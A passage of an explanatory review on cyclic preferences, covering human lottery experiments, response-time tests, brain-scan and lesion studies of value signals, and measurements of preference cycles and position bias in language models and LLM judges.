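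The students also ranked all three lotteries together. In this set, they chose Y over Z 35.5% of the time but ranked Y first of the three 48.5% of the time. A fixed set of criteria, drawn with fixed probabilities, can't explain both results, because any ranking that puts Y first also puts it above Z. Either the third lottery changed how the students compared the other two, or they drew their rankings with different probabilities in the two tasks.

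### Sixty presentations of each choice

Butler and Pogrebna had only two answers to each question from each person, so they could not tell whether a few people cycled consistently or many did so occasionally. In April 2020, Birnbaum tested 22 students on the four sets that had produced the most cycles. He presented each choice 60 times and fitted a true-and-error model to each student's answers.

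There was significant evidence that seven of the 22 students had cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Cycles made up about 14% of the estimated true patterns, and for 20 students the most common pattern was a ranking. Three of the seven had choice rates that satisfied the triangle inequality, so testing only for violations of that inequality would have missed their cycles.

The replication also found cycles, but not the high rate estimated for one set. Birnbaum had estimated from the original answers that 51% of true patterns in that set were the reverse cycle, but in his own experiment the figure was 2%. He had changed the currency to dollars, recruited American students, and let one marble decide the outcome of both gambles, where Butler and Pogrebna had used independent lotteries. Any of these changes, or the many repetitions, might explain the difference. A cycle that nearly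 disappears after such changes is weak evidence of lasting criteria.

The results for individual students are more informative. Birnbaum estimated that one student's preferences formed a cycle 95% of the time, with the student preferring the gamble more likely to pay more in each pair. Because the same marble decided both gambles, this student could have counted the colours on which each gamble paid more. That rule treats each of the three colours as a vote, but the experimenter had supplied the colours, and every vote compared amounts of money.

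Another student gave the same cycle in 110 of 120 rounds on the first two sets, and the ranking Z, X, Y in 113 of 120 rounds on the other two. Counting colours can't explain this, because it predicts a cycle in all four sets. The additive-difference model can, if the student takes the square root of each difference in dollars. Only the choice between Y and Z changes from set to set:

| Set | Y | Z | Y's advantages | Z's advantage | Choice |
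|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8, 8 | 20, 4, 4 | √4 + √4 = 4.00 | √12 = 3.46 | Y |
| 2 | 10, 10, 10 | 27, 5, 5 | √5 + √5 = 4.47 | √17 = 4.12 | Y |
| 3 | 6, 6, 6 | 16, 4, 4 | √2 + √2 = 2.83 | √10 = 3.16 | Z |
| 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 21, 6, 6 | √2 + √2 = 2.83 | √13 = 3.61 | Z |

The same formula also gives X over Y and Z over X in every set, so it reproduces all 12 of the student's usual choices. The formula was fitted after the choices were made, so it proves little about what the student was thinking. But it shows that one evaluator with one goal can explain a stable cycle in real data, as well as the same person's other rankings.

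Some students seem to have followed a simple rule. Five usually preferred the safer gamble even when it could never pay more than the other one, for example taking a certain $8 over a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8. Two of them did so every time. Very consistent choices can therefore come from a shortcut that has little to do with what a person values.

### Fast choices and slow ones

People tend to be slower and less accurate when two options seem close in value, so if errors cause most cycles, the choices in a cycle should include some slow ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues looked for this pattern in two existing datasets. In the first, 60 people chose between lotteries, seeing each of 20 pairs 12 times in each of four conditions. In the second, which Kalenscher and colleagues had collected in a brain scanner, 30 people saw each of ten pairs 20 times.

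Among the 60 people, 20.6% of the possible cycles violated weak stochastic transitivity, and in 54% of those violations all the choices were fast. Among the 30 people, the figures were 15.4% and 90%. A choice counted as fast if the person's average time for it was below their median time for all choices. These results are evidence against near-ties as the main cause of the cycles. They don't rule out alternation between criteria, since a person who follows one clear criterion at a time could also choose quickly.

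The researchers then developed a stricter method that uses every response time. They assume that on each occasion a person feels some strength of preference between x and y, equal to a true value v(x,y) plus noise that averages zero. She takes x if the result is positive and y if it is negative, and answers faster the further it is from zero. The method identifies a preference for x over y if

p(x,y) × F(t|x) ≥ p(y,x) × F(t|y) for every t

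Here p(x,y) is how often she takes x, and F(t|x) is the share of those choices that she makes within time t. The left side is therefore the probability that she takes x within time t, and the right side is the same probability for y. The left side must be at least as large as the right for every t.

Slow choices tend to be errors because an error occurs only when noise outweighs the true preference. The remaining difference is usually small, so it takes longer to judge.

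The proof takes three steps:

1. Answering within time t means feeling a preference stronger than some level s. The condition therefore says that, for every s, a lead of more than s for x is at least as probable as a lead of more than s for y.
2. The average felt preference for x equals the first of these probabilities minus the second, added up over all values of s. It therefore can't be negative.
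3. The noise averages zero, so the average felt preference is v(x,y), and v(x,y) can't be negative either.

If the inequality is strict at some t, v(x,y) is positive. The proof does not require v to be a difference between two fixed scores, so researchers can use the method to identify a preference on each pair separately and then check whether the preferences form a cycle.

One participant in the second dataset chose between pairs of three gambles: a 41% chance of $400, a 38% chance of $425 and a 35% chance of $450. The participant chose the first over the second in 65% of trials, the second over the third in 90%, and the third over the first in 60%. The condition held for all three pairs, so the method confirmed the cycle. Another participant had similar choice rates of 55%, 80% and 60% around a different set of three gambles, but the condition did not hold for the last pair.

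The averages across people were as follows:

| | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with an identified preference | 57% | 77% |
| Possible cycles with an identified preference on every pair | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those that were cyclic | 19% | 14% |
| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity that the method confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The method confirmed far fewer cycles than the simple count of fast choices had suggested. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a cyclic preference, so an unconfirmed violation might still reflect one.

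### Testing the assumptions

The method is more general than most because it assumes that noise averages zero, which does not require errors to be symmetric. But it would count a steady bias as part of the preference. For example, if a large printed prize always drew people towards one gamble in a pair, they would count as preferring that gamble.

The assumption about speed is harder to defend. Psychologists have found in many kinds of task that people make easier choices faster on average. But the proof also requires that only the strength of the felt preference affects speed, and that it does so equally for both options. If one gamble takes longer to understand, or people press one key faster than the other, the condition could indicate the wrong option.

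The researchers assume that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Suppose someone alternates equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of her rankings put A one place above B, and the third puts B two places above A. If she feels a two-place gap twice as strongly as a one-place gap, her average preference between A and B is zero. If her speed fits the assumption, she chooses B less often than A but faster, and the method correctly finds no preference for A. If she answers equally fast whatever the gap, the method wrongly finds a preference for A, and likewise for B over C and C over A, which makes a cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no transitive model with noise can explain their confirmed cycles, but this is true only of models in which speed works as they assume.

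Another problem is that the theorem concerns true probabilities, but the researchers had only 12 or 20 answers per pair and used no significance test for the condition. On raw answers, someone who answers by tossing a coin would meet the condition for one option or the other on 45% of pairs with 12 answers and 35% with 20. If someone always preferred A to B and B to C but tossed a coin between A and C, the method would confirm a cycle 23% of the time with 12 answers and 18% with 20. If they tossed a coin for all three pairs, it would confirm one about 2% of the time with 12 answers. In the larger dataset, the method confirmed about 4% of all possible cycles, so chance could account for a good part of the confirmed ones.

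The share of confirmed cycles was about the same in the first and second halves of the sessions, and with and without a four-second time limit. Fatigue and time pressure are therefore unlikely causes, but these checks don't reduce the sampling error.

In a commentary on Kalenscher and colleagues' *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) analysed the second dataset using only choices, not response times, and also found cycles in a minority of people. They compared models of each person's choice rates. Models that allow cycles fitted best for seven of the 30 people, and transitive models fitted best for 14. The evidence was too weak to classify the other nine. If the two papers number participants the same way, the 14 include the person whose cycle the response-time method confirmed. Brown and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings best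 explained that person's choices.

### What a confirmed cycle can come from

If the assumptions hold, a confirmed cycle means that no single score for each option can represent the person's average preferences. It is not enough to identify what produced those preferences, because a majority vote among several criteria could give positive values of v for all three pairs, and so could regret, selective attention or any other single evaluator that compares pairs.

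The most common confirmed cycles involved several small trades and one large trade in the opposite direction. In the first dataset, people often gave up $1.27 for a slightly better chance of winning, did so again, and then chose the original gamble over the last one. In the second dataset, several of the common cycles ran the other way, with people taking more money in the small trades and a better chance of winning in the large one. None of the ten most common cycles in the first dataset came from the lotteries whose prizes were further apart.

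In all these sets, the gambles with larger prizes had lower chances of winning. The middle gamble of any three is therefore never last on prize, chance or average payoff. If no criterion ranks the middle option last, a majority vote among the criteria can't produce a cycle, and neither can the majority choices of someone who alternates between them. Several criteria could explain these cycles only if at least one ranked a moderate gamble below both a riskier and a safer one. A simpler explanation is that people treat small differences between two gambles differently from large ones.

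## Common value signals and attribute comparison in the brain

A few people cycle reliably when they choose between gambles, so they can't be comparing one fixed total per gamble. Yet many neuroscientists think the brain computes such a total for every option. Others think it compares options one attribute at a time, and the results then compete.

### One value for every option

According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain converts apples, money and free time into amounts on one scale, then chooses the option with the largest amount. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, adds that the scale must represent how much better one option is than another, not only their ranking.

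The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 study in which Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while macaques chose between two juices in varying amounts. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that chooses one unit of grape juice as often as three units of apple juice, implying that it values the two amounts equally. Some neurons fired at roughly the same rate whichever of these amounts the monkey chose. They also fired equally for two units of grape and six of apple.

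*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds of neuron in that experiment. One kind tracked the value of a particular juice on offer, another tracked the value of the chosen juice, and the third tracked which juice the monkey chose. Their activity did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right.

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) offered monkeys three juices, two at a time. A neuron's response to one juice usually did not depend on which other juice was available, a property they call menu invariance. If choices depend only on values of this kind, each option has one fixed score and preference cycles are impossible.

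A common scale also makes the sharper prediction that exchange rates multiply. If one unit of A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one of A must be worth six of C. A monkey that would trade one unit of A for four of C has no preference cycle among single units, but its choices don't fit a single scale on which value is proportional to amount.

The monkeys in the 2008 experiment generally preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. The recordings therefore show menu invariance in animals that weren't cycling, but not what these neurons would do during a cycle. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest looking for the limits of menu invariance in situations that make people choose intransitively. There is better evidence that the signals contribute to choice. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis reports that electrical stimulation showed that the values in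 this region are a cause of choices.

In people, most of the evidence for a common value signal comes from brain scans. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed it in *The root of all value* (2012). The main region is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. Its activity rises with the value of many kinds of reward. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which criticises the hypothesis, describes a study in which activity in part of the region tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. A computer program trained on brain activity from the visual trials could decode value in the auditory ones, and vice versa.

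A scanner measures blood flow in small cubes of tissue, each containing many neurons. Separate groups of neurons for money and for faces could lie side by side in one cube and look like a single scale. Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) offered monkeys bundles of two juices. Some neurons responded equally to different bundles that the monkey valued equally, as a common scale requires. Others in the same region tracked the individual juices.

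### Comparing attributes without a total

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain can work out an option's total value when it has to but usually chooses in other ways. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to know what either is worth. When people can choose which information to uncover, they tend to look at one attribute for all the options before moving to the next, which would be an odd way to calculate each option's total value.

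Hayden and Niv also doubt that the recorded signals represent value. A valuable option attracts attention, raises arousal and prompts more vigorous movement, so activity related to any of these will also correlate with value. With only three or four options, neurons that merely identify each option can appear to encode its value, because some will happen to fire most for the best one. In the same region, some neurons fire less as value rises, and most show no relation to it. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test: two offers of 0.1 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

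Laurence Hunt, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens proposed an alternative in 2014. According to *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons*, their model has options compete both on each attribute and as wholes, with signals for one option suppressing signals for the other at each level. The results feed into a running total for each option, and these totals compete to settle the choice. The macaque study analysed monkeys' choices between options with several attributes and concluded that monkeys compare the attributes directly.

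A simplified calculation shows how this kind of competition can produce a cycle. It assumes that an option's signal on each attribute is its own value minus half its rival's, but never below zero, because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. The three options have the following values on three attributes: A (3, 2, 1), B (2, 1, 3) and C (1, 3, 2).

| Attribute | A's value | B's value | A's signal | B's signal |
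|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by half a point. The floor at zero causes this cycle. Without it, A's signal against B on the third attribute would be −0.5, and the totals would be equal at 3. The floor only matters when two values are far apart, so it makes large differences count for less. If the plain totals of 6 had competed instead, every pair would have tied.

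Comparing attributes separately produces cycles only if the process also distorts large and small differences unequally, as in Tversky's additive-difference model.

### Noise and rescaling in a common currency

If the brain gives each option a single, noisy value, its choices will sometimes form cycles, as with any ranking subject to random error. Rescaling those values could produce more regular cycles. Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, but the same brain has to choose between ice creams on one occasion and cars on another. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that value neurons adapt to the range on offer, so the same span of firing rates covers small values in one setting and large values in another. They use this adaptation to explain an older finding, which Hayden and Niv cite against them, that neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when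 it was worse.

Dividing both values in a pair by the same positive number never changes which is larger, but dividing them by different numbers can. This could happen if the neurons for each juice adapt only to that juice's range. Suppose one serving of A is worth 6, one of B 5 and one of C 4, and each signal is the value divided by the largest recent value of the same juice. In two separate sessions, one comparing A with B and the other B with C, the largest value is 10 for every juice. A beats B by 0.6 to 0.5, and B beats C by 0.5 to 0.4. In a third session, comparing C with A, the largest value is still 10 for C but 20 for A. A's signal for one serving drops to 0.3, so C beats A by 0.4 to 0.3.

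*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) points out that neuronal adaptation would bias choices if it were uncorrected. This doesn't seem to happen in practice, as the paper reports that changing the range of values left monkeys' preferences unchanged. Some later step in the decision must correct for the adaptation.

| Process | Cycles to expect |
|---|---|
| One fixed value per option, no noise | none |
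| One average value per option, with symmetric noise | occasional, and they seldom recur |
| Each option rescaled to its own recent range, without correction | possible if the ranges differ between pairs |
| Attribute differences count in proportion to their size | none |
| Attributes compete and large differences count for less | possible for suitable options, and they recur |

Sripada defends the common currency partly by arguing that it need not produce consistent choices. He treats value as a quantity that the brain assembles during the decision, and that attention, memory and noise can all affect, rather than as the utility function that economists infer from preferences. His main example is decision field theory, a sequential-sampling model that compares the options on one attribute at a time as attention moves at random between attributes.

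The defence succeeds, but it makes the common-currency claim broad enough to allow cycles. Decision field theory involves direct comparison of attributes, so it would also serve as an example of the rival account. If it counts as a common currency because the comparisons add up on one scale, then so does Tversky's model, which can cycle indefinitely. A cycle can refute only the narrower claim that each option has its own value before the comparison starts. Sripada also concedes that people who use shortcuts, such as deciding on the most important attribute alone, don't choose directly by value. He argues that they learn which shortcut to use from how well each has worked, so someone could cycle because of a shortcut they had chosen using a common currency.

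Another possibility, which Hayden and Niv suggest, is that people may learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. Later, many preferred the better of the two losing options to the worse of the two winning ones. That is hard to explain if they had learned the options' true values. But it involves no cycle, because people would make the same choices if they gave each option a single score for how well it did against its original partner. Cycles would require people to learn a separate tendency for each pair.

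Researchers still disagree about what the orbitofrontal cortex does. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review, treats value as one of several competing theories of the region's function.

### Scans of people who cycle

In the study closest to the question, Kalenscher and colleagues scanned people choosing between gambles like Tversky's. They recruited 31 people and excluded four who moved their heads too much. The five gambles ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400, in steps of three percentage points and $25. The pairs appeared in random order, mixed with 240 control trials in which the gambles differed only in prize or only in chance.

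People had little reason to work out a total for each gamble, because the stakes were low. A hundred of the experiment's dollars were worth one euro, only one choice counted, and the average payoffs of the best and worst gambles differed by 19 cents.

Kalenscher and colleagues measured how much of a person's behaviour would have to change to remove every cycle, and classed 17 of the 27 participants as intransitive. Fewer than 5% of simulated people with a fixed ranking and some error scored as high. That benchmark doesn't cover people whose rankings change, and when Brown and colleagues reanalysed the choices, they found good evidence of cycles in fewer people. But at least one participant's cycle is very hard to explain away. This person chose the first gamble over the second every time, the second over the third 80% of the time, and the third over the first 95% of the time. These rates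 add up to 2.75, about seven standard errors above the triangle inequality's limit of 2.

When two gambles were one step apart, the 17 subjects usually chose the one with the larger prize. The further apart the gambles were, the more often they chose the one with the better chance of winning. Rescaling to recent ranges can't easily explain this, because the pairs were mixed together, so every pair shared the same recent history.

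To look for value signals, the researchers gave each gamble a separate score for each pair it appeared in:

score of x against y = ln[p(x,y) / p(y,x)]

where p(x,y) is how often the person took x. A gamble taken 80% of the time scores 1.39 and its rival −1.39. The score of the chosen gamble rose and fell with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper side of the frontal lobes), the posterior parietal cortex and the putamen, a part of the striatum deep in the brain. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the relation ran in the opposite direction, although that region's activity usually rises with value.

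Activity in the first three regions also formed a cycle. On average, it was higher for the first gamble than the second, higher for the second than the third, and higher for the third than the first. Kalenscher and colleagues concluded that value signals in the brain can themselves be intransitive. But they had picked these regions because activity there followed scores calculated from cyclic choices, and they acknowledged that any region chosen this way will show a cycle.

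The result also doesn't show where the cycle arises. Any signal that reflects the outcome of a comparison must cycle if the choices do, even if the signals going into the comparison don't depend on the pair. The brain might hold a fixed value for each prize and each chance, and distort only the differences between them. These scans therefore don't contradict the recordings from monkeys. The scores could also reflect confidence, since a high score means the person made a usual choice on an easy pair.

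Two other regions are more directly linked to attribute comparison. Kalenscher and colleagues fitted Tversky's additive-difference model to each person and calculated how much more weight the prize received than the chance on each pair. Activity in the right insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, was highest when the prize mattered most, while activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain's midline, was highest when the chance did. Neither region responded detectably to the size of the difference in the control trials, where people didn't have to weigh one attribute against the other.

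If this reflects two internal criteria, one for big prizes and one for safety, the cycle would come from a change in their relative weight as the gambles move further apart, because two criteria can't produce a cycle by majority vote. A single evaluator could apply the same rule. The brain data are also weak, because they come from 17 people and the statistical threshold didn't correct for testing the whole brain. The weights changed in step with the distance between the gambles, so a region that responds to how hard it is to trade one attribute for another might show the same pattern.

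People who cycled more also showed a stronger link between the scores and activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the caudate (another part of the striatum) and the anterior cingulate cortex. This is some evidence that cycling involves a distinct way of deciding, but it could equally reflect more effort or stronger preferences on individual pairs.

### Damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe

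If the ventromedial region holds the common scale, damage to it should make choices less consistent. Several studies found that it does. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows, 2012) reported that patients made less accurate preference judgments but decided as fast as other people. In a 2011 study by Camille and colleagues, patients choosing between combinations of foods violated transitivity more often than healthy people. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai took this as evidence that such damage destroys the ability to compute or compare values. The 2023 review *Economic and social values in the brain* is more cautious, noting that the effects are small and that not every study finds them.

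In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable tried to distinguish cyclic preferences from unstable ones. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. In each category, participants saw every possible pair from one set of ten or eleven items once, and every pair from a separate set of five items 15 times.

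For the pairs shown once, the researchers ranked the items by how often each person chose them, then counted how often the person chose a lower-ranked item over a higher-ranked one. Each such choice belongs to a cycle of three, because if someone chose X over Y but chose Y more often overall, they must also have chosen Y over some Z, and Z over X. However, the measure is the share of choices that go against the ranking, not the number of cycles.

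| Group | Choices against the ranking |
|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 9.9% |
| Other frontal damage | 9.1% |
| Healthy | 5.7% |
| Tossing a coin for every pair | about 23% |

The patients' choices were far from random. The difference between the ventromedial and healthy groups was barely significant on a one-sided test, and other frontal damage had almost the same effect.

The repeated choices allowed a test of the triangle inequality. No one with ventromedial damage violated it significantly in any category. One person with other frontal damage and four healthy people did, nearly always when choosing between gambles. If ventromedial damage removed a common scale and left people comparing attributes, those patients should have had more violations than the others, assuming that comparing attributes produces cycles for the kind of options used.

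Yu and colleagues conclude that the patients' preferences were transitive "without exception", but the data don't support so strong a claim, because the test can miss a real cycle when people make errors. If someone has a stable cyclic preference but errs 20% of the time, their three choice rates add up to 2.4, which is only about two standard errors above the limit of 2 with 15 answers per pair. If they err a third of the time, the total drops to 2 and the test can't detect the cycle. One patient chose artwork D over C 67% of the time, C over E 80% and E over D 53%. These rates add up to exactly 2, so they fit changing rankings, a noisy cycle, or a ranking with a near-tie between D and E.

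Yu and colleagues measured noise by fitting a sequential-sampling model to each person's choices and response times. The random fluctuations in the evidence were larger in people with ventromedial damage (0.12) than in healthy people (0.09) or those with other frontal damage (0.07), and no other feature of the model differed between the groups. Patients with larger fluctuations also made more choices against their ranking. But the model starts from each person's average ranking, so it would count even a stable preference against that ranking as noise. It also doesn't explain why people with other frontal damage made nearly as many choices against the ranking as the ventromedial group, despite having the smallest fluctuations.

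Other work still makes instability a plausible explanation. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), switching off the orbitofrontal cortex made the relative values of drinks shift erratically and choices more variable. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (2019) reports brain scans of healthy people choosing between lotteries. Activity in regions associated with value, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, varied with how inconsistent each choice was. Both results are consistent with a system that computes values imprecisely and has no stable preference cycle.

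Damage might also change which attributes matter. Vaidya, Sefranek and Fellows (2017), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage alters how specific attributes are weighed*, found effects on particular attributes, which a general increase in noise would not predict. A lasting change in the weights would change a patient's preferences without producing cycles. If the weights drifted from one choice to the next, the patient's rankings would keep changing and cycles would occasionally appear.

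The lesion studies therefore favour instability over stable cycles, but they hardly test whether patients compare attributes separately. Yu and colleagues selected artworks and chocolate bars that people liked about equally, and gambles with equal average payoffs. They didn't arrange the attributes so that counting advantages would produce a cycle, as May did with hypothetical marriage partners. A patient who always compared options attribute by attribute could therefore have made these choices without cycling.

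## How often language models cycle and how much the questioning contributes

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question in many separate conversations, so fatigue and memory don't affect its answers. But the answers can depend on which option comes first, and this alone can produce preference cycles.

### Drawing preferences from a model

Most experimenters use forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which outcome it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B".

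A single reply is weak evidence of a model's preference, because a model usually draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Researchers can estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly. Song and colleagues asked about each pair of gambles ten times in each order, which gave 20 answers per pair. Researchers can also read the probabilities directly, which avoids sampling error. Before choosing a token, a model computes a number called a logit for every possible token, and the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" is the logarithm of the odds of "A" against "B". Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, recorded these differences while seven models with public weights chose between investment portfolios. For five proprietary models, they relied mainly on repeated answers.

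Researchers then often fit a score to each option. Mazeika and colleagues gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

p(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These averages are fixed scores, so the fitted majority choices can never cycle, and researchers have to look for cycles in the original answers.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, objected that merely stating a preference has no consequences for the model. They had 20 models choose between two questions, mostly from Quora, and then answer the chosen one. In another experiment, the models chose between two professional tasks and began work on the chosen one. The experimenters stopped the work after 300 tokens, but the models could not have known this when they chose.

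### How the order of the options creates a cycle

Suppose a model has fixed scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but adds 3 to whichever option comes first. The table gives the first option's lead in log-odds. A positive lead means the model will probably choose the first option.

| Pair | First option's lead in this order | First option's lead in the opposite order | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
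| A, then B | 1 + 3 = 4 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 1 |
| B, then C | 1 + 3 = 4 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 1 |
| C, then A | −2 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | −2 |

An experimenter who used only the first order would record A over B, B over C, and C over A. Using only the opposite order would give the reverse cycle. Buchanan and Foster subtract one lead from the other and halve the result, which cancels the bonus and restores the ranking ABC.

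Averaging the choice rates from both orders also restores the ranking, but it makes the preferences look weaker. This model chooses A over B 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% when B comes first, for an average of 55%.

A fixed order can also hide a lack of preferences. If A were always listed before B and C, and B before C, a model that always chose the first option would appear to rank them A, B, C. If the order were random for each pair, the same model's choices would be random too, and on average one in four sets of three options would form a cycle.

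Real models can be strongly biased toward one label or position. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios and scored each model from 0 (always chose the same label) to 1 (chose both labels equally often). Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. Such a bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, so they also gave seven models pairs of different portfolios, showing each pair in both orders. The models never chose the same position both times in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. They did so in 14% of comparisons that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of comparisons between portfolios designed to be equally attractive.

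It is unclear whether reasoning before answering reduces position bias. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models that can reason first had much smaller position biases than the others. But when Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning first, the bias became stronger in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, it roughly tripled relative to the model's sensitivity to expected return. Models trained to reason may differ in this respect from models that are only told to.

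### Cycles and capability

Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and computed the probability of a cycle. It fell steeply as models' scores rose on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and was below 1% for the largest models.

Wang and colleagues found a similar trend on questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. They showed each pair only once, in random order, and counted cycles in the raw choices, so position bias and sampling noise contributed to the cycle rate. When they excluded the six models with the strongest position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 but remained significant. The rank correlation for the remaining models (−0.43) was no longer significant.

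On work tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.41 to −0.63 across six alternative measures of capability, two of which covered only 15 and 16 of the 20 models. Without seven strongly biased models, the correlation with the main measure was −0.25 and not significant. With only 13 models, a correlation had to be stronger than about −0.55 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate trend.

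Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider a cycle incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from inconsistent utilities. That is reasonable if the concern is that someone could exploit the model, but a cycle caused by the order of the options is not evidence of several criteria.

Buchanan and Foster corrected for order before checking transitivity. They report scores from 0.957 to 1.000, although their table also includes Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. Gemma 2's score also varied with wording, from 0.986 with the main prompt to 0.890 with a version that replaced "options" and "choose" with more neutral words.

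Song and colleagues ran 600 statistical tests on ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against a transitive model of preference, and seven of those came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from just one of the six prompt formats, which gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. Only one combination of language model, gambles and format violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. A cycle that depends on the prompt's format is more likely to be an artifact of how the question was asked than a lasting preference.

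All 11 violations came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions. The base models, which had no such training, passed every test, but this may be weak evidence about their preferences. A model that always named the first gamble would choose each gamble exactly half the time once both orders were pooled, and those rates satisfy both conditions. They would favour a mixture of rankings over an unrestricted statistical model by nearly 20 to one, because mixtures allow only 5% of the possible combinations of choice rates, but they would give no evidence for or against weak stochastic transitivity. A mixture of rankings was the best statistical model for the base versions, as it would be if they had chosen by position or at random.

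### Cycles in models used as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two other models has answered an instruction better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges on AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions produced a cycle among three models' answers. The rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% however much the models differed in quality, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. For more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences when the order of the answers was swapped.

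GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where none of its preferences depended on the order in which the answers were shown. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because Xu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. They suggest that the judge has hidden criteria that produce cycles among answers of similar quality. That explanation is more plausible for these cycles than for most, but a single evaluator that compares pairs could also produce them.

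They tried several remedies:

- Averaging over both orders gave GPT-4-Turbo between 17% and 44% fewer cycles than showing each pair in one random order. It gave GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly more, perhaps because averaging left many of its preferences close to a tie.
- A checklist of what a good answer should contain reduced cycles marginally.
- Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but increased cycles.
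- Allowing ties increased both position bias and cycles.

The effect of reasoning is further evidence that position bias isn't the only cause, since otherwise the two should have fallen together.

Another approach is to reduce the effect of cycles on rankings. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often each beats one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues tried each of 20 models as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every opponent. They proposed comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results, which raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The judge's preferences still cycle on individual instructions, but the cycles largely cancel out when averaged over many. GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences among the 20 models contained no cycles.

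*ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing cyclic preferences from the data used to train judges. This could make cycles rarer whatever their cause, so a low cycle rate in a judge trained this way would be poor evidence about how it compares answers.

### Why the rates differ

The published rates are hard to compare because the experimenters chose different options and counted cycles differently.

| Experiment | Options | Sets of three that cycle | Rate if a model tossed coins |
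|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | states of the world | below 1% in the largest models | 25% |
| Buchanan and Foster | investment portfolios | 0% to 4.3% in 11 models, 14.3% in Claude 4.5 Haiku | 50% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | answers to instructions | 4.0% to 8.5% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | answers to instructions | 20.9% to 22.9% | 25% |

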